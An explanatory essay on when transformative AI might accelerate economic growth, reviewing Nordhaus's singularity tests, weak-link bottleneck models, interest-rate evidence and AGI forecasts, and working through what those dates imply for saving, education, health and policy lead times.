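In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues explain exponential growth as the result of rising research effort offsetting falling research productivity. On this account, growth has been about 2 percent because these two large changes have roughly cancelled out, and they need not continue to do so. Rich countries can't keep sending a larger share of their people into research indefinitely, and populations are growing more slowly, so growth may fade. AI systems that did research could instead speed up growth.

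### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of an article he published in 2021, Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should look like as a singularity approaches. He used "singularity" to mean growth of more than 20 percent a year.

In his model, computers and software, which he calls information capital, improve rapidly while the number of workers hardly changes. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, businesses spend a shrinking share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper, and scarce labour holds growth back. If it is above 1, they spend a growing share on information capital, until it produces almost everything, including more of itself.

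Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 percent more productive every year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant. Once capital does nearly all the production, the growth rate rises exponentially and output follows a double exponential. That curve has no singular date, so Nordhaus's singularity, like Kurzweil's, is a threshold.

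He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a coming singularity | What he found | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, on either side | none |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | none |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising | Rising by about half a point a year since 2000 | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
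| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly | none |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising | more than a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology, in case official figures miss its benefits | Rising | No broad rise | none |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to calculate dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of all income. He projected when capital's share of American income would reach that level, and did the same for information capital's share of the capital stock. The date based on capital's share of income is especially doubtful because nobody fully understands why that share has risen. Some analysts attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

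He also examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Total consumption would grow faster if people spent a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. They instead spent a slightly smaller share on such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

All six tests look for labour being replaced gradually over decades. Annual statistics would provide only one or two readings during the seventeen months of Chan and colleagues' central case. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's article, one commenter thought the tests relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data, though he still counted them as evidence against an early singularity. He also argued that acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, and that about forty years of relative stagnation should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to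 40 years.

### The same tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise every month with twelve indicators. The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the other three. It thinks the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall at first and would probably fall in the end, because each machine would produce more. Nordhaus expected a rise, so his negative result on that test may not count against a singularity.

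For each indicator, the lab estimates the trend and the usual fluctuations up to 2019. It then simulates the years since, assuming the indicator stayed near its 2010 level and fluctuated as before. If the actual value is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, the lab rates it as strong evidence of a transformation. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles is rated as mild evidence. The table gives the July 2026 ratings.

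| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of the money spent on a product goes to owners of capital along its supply chain |

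Six of the twelve indicators are above the 80th percentile. If nothing had changed and the indicators were unrelated, two or three would be expected there by chance. But several indicators measure similar things, and because they are compared with their 2010 level, an old upward trend can earn a high rating just by continuing. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. Output and productivity, which would have to accelerate in any economic singularity, have not departed from their past patterns.

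AI could hardly have affected those figures much yet. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Even if AI had doubled what people achieved in those hours, the increase in use would have added only about 1.5 percent to output.

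### The bottleneck argument

Suppose the workers in a furniture workshop spend half their time cutting wood and half assembling the pieces. If a machine makes cutting instantaneous, they can assemble all day and produce twice as much. A better cutting machine can't raise output further, because assembly still takes as long as before. Similarly, if half of an economy's output comes from tasks that nobody can speed up or replace, speeding up the rest without limit can at most double output.

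Jones and Tonetti call such slow tasks weak links. They give a more general formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while people do as much of the others as before:

output afterwards / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that went to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output doubles, as in the workshop. The table shows how many times larger output becomes for other values.

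| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of output | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, one third of output | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of output | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent of output | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential and output becomes infinite in every row. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but Nordhaus could not distinguish that elasticity from 1. Neither finding measures substitution between individual tasks, so the right column of the table remains uncertain.

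Jones writes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which hypothesis to test or which calculation to run.

Jones and Tonetti estimate which tasks machines took over each year to measure how much past growth came from automation. They calculate that without new automation after 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines contributed mainly by getting better at the tasks they had taken over, improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But Jones and Tonetti got the automation rate from ChatGPT's Deep Research, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from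 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The paper, subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, then simulates a future in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving faster than people by the same margin as they have in American business. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. If machines eventually do every task in this version, income becomes infinite around 2060, only about a dozen years after Roodman's singular date.

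The two versions differ mainly in a number that works much like the returns ratio r. Growth explodes if this number is above 1, and it is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. By Jones and Tonetti's formula for estimating it, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the slow version's number to about 1.3, while halving the automation rate alone would lower it to about 0.6. Reasonable changes can therefore put the slow version on either side of 1. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but Stanford's tracker shows no such jump in output.

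### If machines do every task

Weak links limit growth only while some tasks still need people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2019 paper, as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. In an ordinary economy, adding machines raises output by less and less because there are too few workers to use them. If AI systems can do everything a worker can, the economy can use its output to build more machines that also serve as workers and researchers.

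With Jones and Tonetti's starting values, $100 worth of capital produces $40 a year. The economy invests a fifth of this, or $8, and $5 worth of capital wears out, so the stock of capital grows by 3 percent. If machines do all the work and their productivity doubles, $100 worth produces $80, investment is $16, and the stock grows by 11 percent. If their productivity doubles again, the stock grows by 27 percent. Better machines therefore raise the growth rate permanently, whereas in the bottleneck examples they raise only the level of output.

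Davidson also argued that a century of steady growth can't rule out a new acceleration. Steady growth is expected after the demographic transition broke the loop between people and ideas, and it doesn't show how fast an economy would grow if AI systems restored that loop.

Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation with machines eventually doing every task, with people always doing 3 percent of tasks, and with a case in between. When machines do everything, growth explodes. When people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so even good data over that whole period might not show which one the economy was on.

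The remaining disagreement is about how soon and how completely machines will replace people. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario at 13 percent in 2040, but expects at least 30 percent by then because of earlier automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

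Economists don't all expect slow change, and the same economist may consider very different paths. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's reasons for expecting AI to have only a modest effect on growth over the next decade or two, at least. Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper with three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios show the effects of different speeds of automation, and the abstract gives no reason to think one speed more likely than another.

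### What interest rates imply

Bond prices may reveal investors' views about future growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders can demand more interest.

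In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues drew on the low real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that transformative AI is unlikely within that period if the efficient market hypothesis holds, meaning that market prices reflect the available information. Otherwise, markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

In a simple version of the standard theory,

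real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 3 percent. Now suppose that everyone is certain growth will stay at 2 percent for ten years and then jump to 20 percent for twenty. Average growth over the thirty years is 14 percent, so a thirty-year loan must pay about 15 percent.

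The effect is much smaller if investors are unsure whether growth will explode. In the explosive case, people become almost seventy times as rich, so a fixed payment in thirty years is worth very little to them. A bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on its value if growth stays normal. A 10 percent chance of an explosion lowers the price by about 10 percent, which raises the yearly rate from 3 percent to only 3.3 percent. Even a 50 percent chance raises it to just 5.2 percent. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion, but investors may still think the chance is large enough to matter.

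Ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded roughly 2 percent during most of 2025. In July 2026, Stanford's lab rated the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of a transformation, having rated it neutral in an earlier edition of its tracker. By the calculation above, a 10 percent chance of explosion or extinction within the decade would add about one percentage point to the real rate. Real yields rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, so a rise of one point could easily have another cause.

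Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. It may bring more of the same goods, which makes each extra dollar less valuable, but it may also bring goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for a fatal disease. Someone who expects to be able to buy such a cure in fifteen years has a strong reason to save for it, which would lower interest rates.

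The extinction half of the argument also depends on how people behave when they fear a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of dying in one still has an 80 percent chance of having to repay what they borrowed, and may prefer to prepare for the outcome in which saving helps. Investors who think growth might stop would also lend at lower rates, which could hide the effect of others who expect explosive growth.

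Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason for interest rates to rise even more. In his model, income moves from workers to whoever controls AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand. One-year rates rise to 10–16 percent if control of AI is proportional to wealth, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. Actual rates are far below that range, so investors either don't expect the change soon or don't expect wealth to matter in this way.

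### Forecasts with different definitions

Forecasters can use information that statistics and bond prices miss, but they often answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Metaculus, a forecasting site, combines the predictions of anyone who takes part. The table gives the institute's results from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and the forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

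| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several tests, including a form of the Turing test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | General AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questions, assembles a complicated model car, and answers exam and programming questions well | October 2032 |
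| Superforecasters | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 |

The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put an 80 percent chance on most of the panel agreeing by then that it exists. Someone who holds both views therefore gives AGI only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The institute's definition is also demanding, because a single occupation in which AI falls short delays the date. This accounts for some of the gap between the two groups of forecasts, but we can't tell how much because nobody has asked the same people both questions under the same conditions.

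The expert panel may also be too cautious. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But better benchmark scores would not necessarily bring forward a date that depends on every occupation.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures forecast more specific stages, such as AI systems that can do the work of the best programmers. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, or a year of work, in the second half of 2028, after about 7.4 doublings. If the doubling time shrank, as in *AI 2027*, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours sooner.

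These forecasts do not predict when economic growth will speed up. An AI system could meet Metaculus's definition in 2032 while hospitals, builders and courts still worked at their old speed. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. American adults surveyed by the Korinek team had more moderate expectations. Their median answers fit a scenario in which output rises by 8 percent by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent.

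## What the dates imply for saving, work and study

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, advised people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", saying it won't matter in 10 or 20 years. He was speaking on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin, and told them that "we're in the singularity" (The Singju Post, 2026). His advice is a clear example of drawing a practical conclusion from an expected date, though he did not base that date on a fitted curve.

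Musk expects AI to take over office work first and humanoid robots to take over physical work later. Output would grow faster than the money supply, so prices would fall, and everyone would have a "universal high income". When Diamandis asked how this income would work, Musk said it was "not like I got this all figured out". He predicted that the transition would bring social unrest and great prosperity at the same time.

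Falling prices don't support the advice, because people would still need money to buy things. If prices fall by 90 percent, $10,000 in cash buys what $100,000 buys today, but a person with no savings or income still can't buy anything. Savings become pointless only if people receive money or goods without having to own anything, and Musk hasn't worked out how that would happen. He also said he doesn't know what happens beyond the "event horizon" of the singularity, so he can't know that savings will be useless there.

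### The replies

Musk said in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Rogelberg (2026) collected economists' reactions in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that work is heading towards full automation but doubted the timeline, because robots are still expensive and specialised. Samuel Solomon of Temple University asked whether everyone would share in the gains, and thought the political will for a basic income would be hard to find.

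The retirement advice drew sharper replies. Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) reports that the Wharton economist Olivia Mitchell called it risky and potentially damaging. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson, who founded a New Zealand investment firm, objected to people relying on the hope that future governments will provide for them. Musk's own retirement does not depend on his being right, since Fortune (2026) put his wealth at more than $1.1 trillion in June.

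The economist Allison Schrager gave the fullest answer in a Bloomberg column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026). She calls herself an AI optimist. The full text, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, considers several possible futures. If AI resembles railways or electricity, markets will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is far more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. They will probably also pay more for human care, because wages will rise for people who do what AI can't. If AI disappoints, share prices may fall for years. Musk would be right only if AI kills everyone, and she doesn't think anyone should plan a retirement around that possibility.

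### Three steps from a date to a savings decision

Musk's advice follows from a predicted singularity date only if the date is right, the change reaches households soon afterwards, and savings then lose their value. Each step can fail separately. Someone who gives the first a 90 percent chance, the second 80 percent if the first holds, and the third 70 percent if both do, is left with only about a 50 percent chance that savings won't matter.

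The change must also come before the money is needed. A worker who retires in 2031 and correctly expects abundance in 2046 still has to pay for fifteen years of retirement.

The third step depends on which of four outcomes follows.

| Outcome | What happens to a household | Value of an extra dollar of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | Wages continue, and retired people live on savings and pensions | The usual value |
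| Shared abundance | Everyone has a high income, with or without work | Close to nothing |
| Wages lost, capital gains | Machines replace workers, and their owners receive the income | More than usual, perhaps many times more |
| Catastrophe | People die, or property stops meaning anything | Nothing |

Shared abundance and catastrophe both make saving less valuable, though they have opposite effects on people's lives. Savings might keep some value under shared abundance, because a house in a particular place or another person's attention could stay scarce.

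When wages disappear, the value of savings depends on what they are invested in. Shares in a wide range of companies would probably capture some of the gains, unlike shares in one firm that AI drives out of business. A government might also tax wealth heavily to support people who had lost their wages. A stock market crash after AI falls short of expectations belongs to the ordinary-growth scenario, with bad luck for savers. The crash would shrink a retired person's savings but make each remaining dollar more necessary.

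### How much to save

A simple example shows how the probability of the two outcomes without any value for savings should affect a decision. A person earns 1 in the first period of life, saves a share s of it, and lives on those savings in a second period of the same length. There is no interest, and both periods count equally. Satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, so a given percentage rise in spending is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. With probability p, savings turn out not to matter. The person then chooses s to maximise

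ln(1 − s) + (1 − p)·ln(s)

At the best choice, a little more saving costs as much satisfaction now as it is expected to add later:

1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s

and therefore

s = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

The table gives the results for this case and for a more realistic one, with 40 years of work and 20 of retirement, where the formula becomes s = 20(1 − p)/(40 + 20(1 − p)).

| Probability p that savings won't matter | Share to save, two equal periods | Share to save, 40 years of work and 20 of retirement |
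|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% |

The best share to save falls by less than in proportion to the probability. In the first example, at p = 0.5, a proportional cut would leave a person saving 25 percent, but the best share is 33 percent. The first dollars saved for old age are worth the most, because without them the person would have almost nothing to live on.

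The best share never reaches zero while p is below 1, so Musk's advice goes too far unless he is certain of the future he describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives general AI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. If the other two steps keep their probabilities of 80 and 70 percent, p is 0.22 and the best share in the first example is 44 percent, not far below the 50 percent that is best when p is zero.

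### When wages might disappear

The example leaves out the outcome in which savings matter most. Suppose that the second period is the later part of a career, at the same wage of 1. A person who is sure of that wage has no reason to save. Now add a 10 percent chance that AI eliminates the wage and leaves only savings to live on. The best choice then satisfies

1/(1 − s) = 0.9/(1 + s) + 0.1/s

which gives s = 20 percent. A small chance of losing all pay therefore raises saving from nothing to a fifth of income. If there is also an 80 percent chance that savings won't matter, so that the ordinary wage has only a 10 percent chance of continuing, the best share is still about 10 percent. Someone who thinks Musk is probably right thus has reason to save more than someone who expects nothing to change.

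Logarithmic satisfaction exaggerates this effect because it treats having nothing to spend as infinitely bad. If the state replaced a fifth of the lost wage, the 20 percent would fall to 11 percent.

If paid work ends early, people also have fewer years to save and more years without wages to pay for. In the example with 40 years of work and 20 of retirement, a person saves a third of her pay. If she knew her wages would end after 20 years and she would live on savings for the other 40, she would have to save two thirds. A short timeline can therefore justify saving twice as much of one's pay or saving nothing, depending on who receives the income from machines.

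In Maresca's model, households compete for control of AI, which gives each a further reason to save in this outcome. But when all households save more, their shares of control stay the same, so they give up spending without gaining anything, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Degrees and careers

Someone who has saved too much can fairly easily reverse it by spending the money later, although she can't get back what she would have enjoyed when younger. Saving too little is harder to correct. With 3 percent interest and 40 years to build up a pension, a person who skips the first ten years must save 58 percent more in each remaining year to reach the same pension. If she skips the first twenty, she must save 2.8 times as much.

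Students cannot get back the years they spend on education. Musk told Diamandis it wasn't clear to him why anyone would be in college now except for the social experience. Suppose a four-year degree costs a student four years' pay and then raises pay by half. A student who starts in 2026 recovers that cost in 2038, eight years after graduating. One who starts ten years of medical training in 2026, and then earns two and a half times as much as without it, breaks even in about 2043. If wages ended in 2036, at the beginning of Musk's range, the college student would have lost one year's pay overall and the medical student ten. If wages ended in 2046, both would have gained.

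How much the loss matters depends on the outcome. Under shared abundance, neither student needs the money, and the degree only takes up years they might have preferred to spend on something else. If wages disappear and no other income replaces them, the medical student has ten years' less pay to live on. Under ordinary growth, a student who gave up the degree earns less for the rest of her career.

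Most degrees let students reconsider each year, which makes them less risky than their full length suggests. Some students who leave can return. Musk deferred a PhD at Stanford after a few days, and says the university has since told him several times that he can come back for free. Most people who drop out can't count on such an offer, but a formal leave of absence keeps open the option of returning, with few drawbacks.

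Despite their dispute, Musk and his critics make forecasts that all favour careers involving physical tasks or personal contact. Musk expects office work to go first because it needs no robots, Marinescu thinks robots will stay expensive for some time, and Schrager expects carers to earn more. But if many people move into the same occupations, pay there will rise less, and a person who dislikes nursing but switches to it would have to do work she dislikes every day, whether or not AI ever took her old job.

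### Children and health

Waiting to decide whether to have a child keeps both options open only for a limited time. It feels cautious because having a child is irreversible, but after a certain age the choice not to have one can't be reversed either. A woman who is 30 in 2026 will be 49 in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. The dates also tend to move later as new data come in, as Roodman's did, so the uncertainty a couple is waiting out may never clear.

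Much of what people want from having children, such as the years of living with them, doesn't depend on when transformative change comes. Worries about a child's future career matter little if abundance is shared, but a good deal if wages disappear. A couple who think catastrophe is likely have a more serious reason to hesitate, because their child might die young. They still have to weigh a life that might be short against no life at all, and growth curves can't be used to make that comparison.

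The prospect of faster medical progress makes staying alive more valuable. Diamandis said on the podcast that the important thing is "not to die from something stupid" before the solutions come, and Musk thought lifespans would probably increase significantly within ten years. Diamandis co-founded a company that sells detailed health examinations, and during the conversation he invited Musk to have one.

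His advice is sound, but the possible breakthrough strengthens the case for it less than he implies. Suppose a healthier habit raises a person's chance of living until 2047 from 60 to 65 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that medicine will then give everyone still alive another 40 years. The possible breakthrough adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.2 years of expected life, or about ten weeks, to the habit's ordinary benefits. If the chance of a breakthrough is 50 percent, it adds a year.

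Giving up smoking or treating high blood pressure is worthwhile whether or not a breakthrough comes. Other choices are bets on when it will come. A person who keeps smoking because they expect AI to cure lung cancer, or who takes an untested drug in the hope of living until the breakthrough, may do damage that later medicine can't repair.

Longer lives would also make saving more important. If retirement lasted 40 years instead of 20 after the same 40 years of work, the share of income a worker needed to save would rise from a third to a half.

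### What people have done so far

People could already be acting on when they expect transformative change, but surveys mostly ask about losing a job to AI in the next few years. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. They found no statistically significant effect of AI on job openings or layoffs in the most exposed occupations. They also cite earlier research showing that workers change their spending when they fear a layoff, even if it never comes.

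In a survey for the Federal Reserve, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after accounting for income and other differences (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*). Economists would instead expect such fears to increase saving.

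This doesn't show that worried workers had adopted Musk's view. They may already have been short of money. The survey also treated saving as separate from investing, so someone who planned to move money from a bank account into shares could have reported saving less. The share of all workers who expected to save less rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025, but only about 10 percent feared losing their own job to AI, so an 8-point difference among them adds less than one point to the total. Affordability mattered more, as 35 percent of workers who could buy less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the rest.

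Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found in *Threats of AI?* that workers in Luxembourg who saw a greater risk from AI and other new technology paid more into voluntary pensions. The effect came mainly from people in less stable positions. This need not conflict with the American survey, which asked what people expected to do, while the Luxembourg study looked at pension contributions. Many Americans also have little room to save less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of adults had enough set aside for three months of expenses.

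Students seem to have responded more. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in the 2025–26 academic year. Enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average. In Gallup's October 2025 survey, *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16 percent of students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. But 14 percent of those taking a bachelor's degree said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason they enrolled, so expectations about AI lead some people to enter education and may deter others.

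*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a smaller study, found almost no net effect on whether students choose computing. Of the 80 high school students who answered the question, 11 percent said generative AI had made them more inclined to study computing and 10 percent said less inclined. Students who do switch are probably reacting to how recent graduates have fared, as earlier students did when demand for workers changed. That is a sensible way to plan for the next five years, even for students who don't expect a singularity.

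UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. The date had little effect on when people expected their own jobs to be automated. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried, perhaps because a distant date seemed more believable. The experiment took place in March 2024, and people might react differently now that AI has improved a great deal.

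### The case for acting on a short timeline

Some people rearrange their lives around an early date, and the savings example partly supports them. In the two-period case, a person who puts p at 0.9 and isn't worried about losing her wages should save 9 percent of her income. She can also point out that people who carry on as usual are betting too, since they treat p as zero.

Her best argument is that some things only have value before the date. If her work or donations could make a catastrophe less likely, they have to come before it, and a larger pension can't replace them afterwards. The same is true of time with a parent who may not live to see better medicine. If she expects abundance, she can put off the trips and purchases that will become cheap and spend her money now on what can't wait.

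The argument depends on her figure of 0.9. If savings do turn out to matter, she will live in old age on a tenth of what she spent when young. No fitted curve can justify that much confidence, because the date is only the first of the three steps and small changes in the data or the equation move it by decades. She may have better evidence from her own work on AI, but it would bear more on when machines will become capable than on who will receive the income they produce. She can still act on her belief while limiting her losses if it is wrong, for example by taking a year's leave instead of resigning, or by cutting her saving only to the amount her employer will match.

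## What the dates imply for public policy and institutions

A household can change its plans within months, but governments usually need years to pass laws, revise school curricula or extend power grids. How change is spread over time therefore matters more to institutions than its average speed. Suppose that AI capability doubles ten times in ten years, and that a law takes three years to write and pass. If the doublings come at even intervals, any law takes effect three doublings after lawmakers begin it. If capability follows a hyperbola with B = 1, a law begun after five years takes effect 1.3 doublings later, and one begun after seven years, 8.3 doublings later.

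Lawmakers in year seven would have had little reason to hurry. The latest doubling had taken three years, so progress looked slower than it would have if the doublings had been evenly spaced.

A slower curve gives more warning. Roodman's curve for world output has a singular date of 2047, and growth reaches twice its 2019 rate in 2033. The remaining 14 years are enough time for most laws, but a new curriculum would have to be ready within a year or two for children to follow it from their first year of school to their last. In the models of AI research, the whole process takes months.

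New York enacted its RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI, in December 2025, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, about a year later, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Physical protection can take longer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

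### The lead-time calculation

Li and colleagues calculate how early a response has to start. In their model of random improvements, if B is 0.39 and each improvement doubles software efficiency, the remaining time is 4.22 times the current expected doubling time on average, but in one case in twenty it is less than 2.148 times. A response that takes L months is therefore 95 percent likely to be ready before the singular date only if it starts while

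expected doubling time ≥ L / 2.148

For a twelve-month response, the expected doubling time must still be at least 5.6 months. The table applies the same rule to other responses.

| Time the response takes | Expected doubling time at the latest safe start | Average remaining time at that start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 days | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 5.6 months | 24 months |
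| 3 years | 17 months | 6 years |
| 10 years | 4.7 years | 20 years |

To be 95 percent sure of finishing a response in time, a planner has to start when the average forecast still leaves twice as much time as the response needs. Uncertainty about the date is a reason to start earlier, because the date could come unusually soon.

Chan and colleagues' central case starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is below 5.6 months. A twelve-month response begun on the first day of full automation would have a 14 percent chance of coming too late. Waiting for proof leaves much less time, because an observer in this model needs nine doublings to tell acceleration from steady progress, and by then only a response that takes 26 days or less meets the 95 percent standard.

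These figures depend heavily on the model. The twelve-month response must start by the time the doubling time falls to 3.5 months if each improvement adds 1 percent to efficiency, or to 7.8 months if each multiplies efficiency by ten. The returns ratio r matters as much. With chance left out, the latest starting point is a doubling time of 1.6 months if r is 1.2, 2.8 months if r is 1.39 and 5.6 months if r is 1.9. If r is 1 or less, or if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the researchers, there is no singular date and the rule gives no deadline.

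The rule also treats the singular date as the deadline, although institutions could lose control of events before then. It applies to software efficiency once AI systems do all the research. Forecasters put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about four months, but the time horizon is a different quantity, so using that figure in the formula would give a meaningless answer. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

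### What cannot wait for better AI

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case for preparing early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at more than half, and think it could well start by 2035.

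They illustrate the strain by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. Faster technological progress does not make people think faster, but the Cuban Missile Crisis now lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

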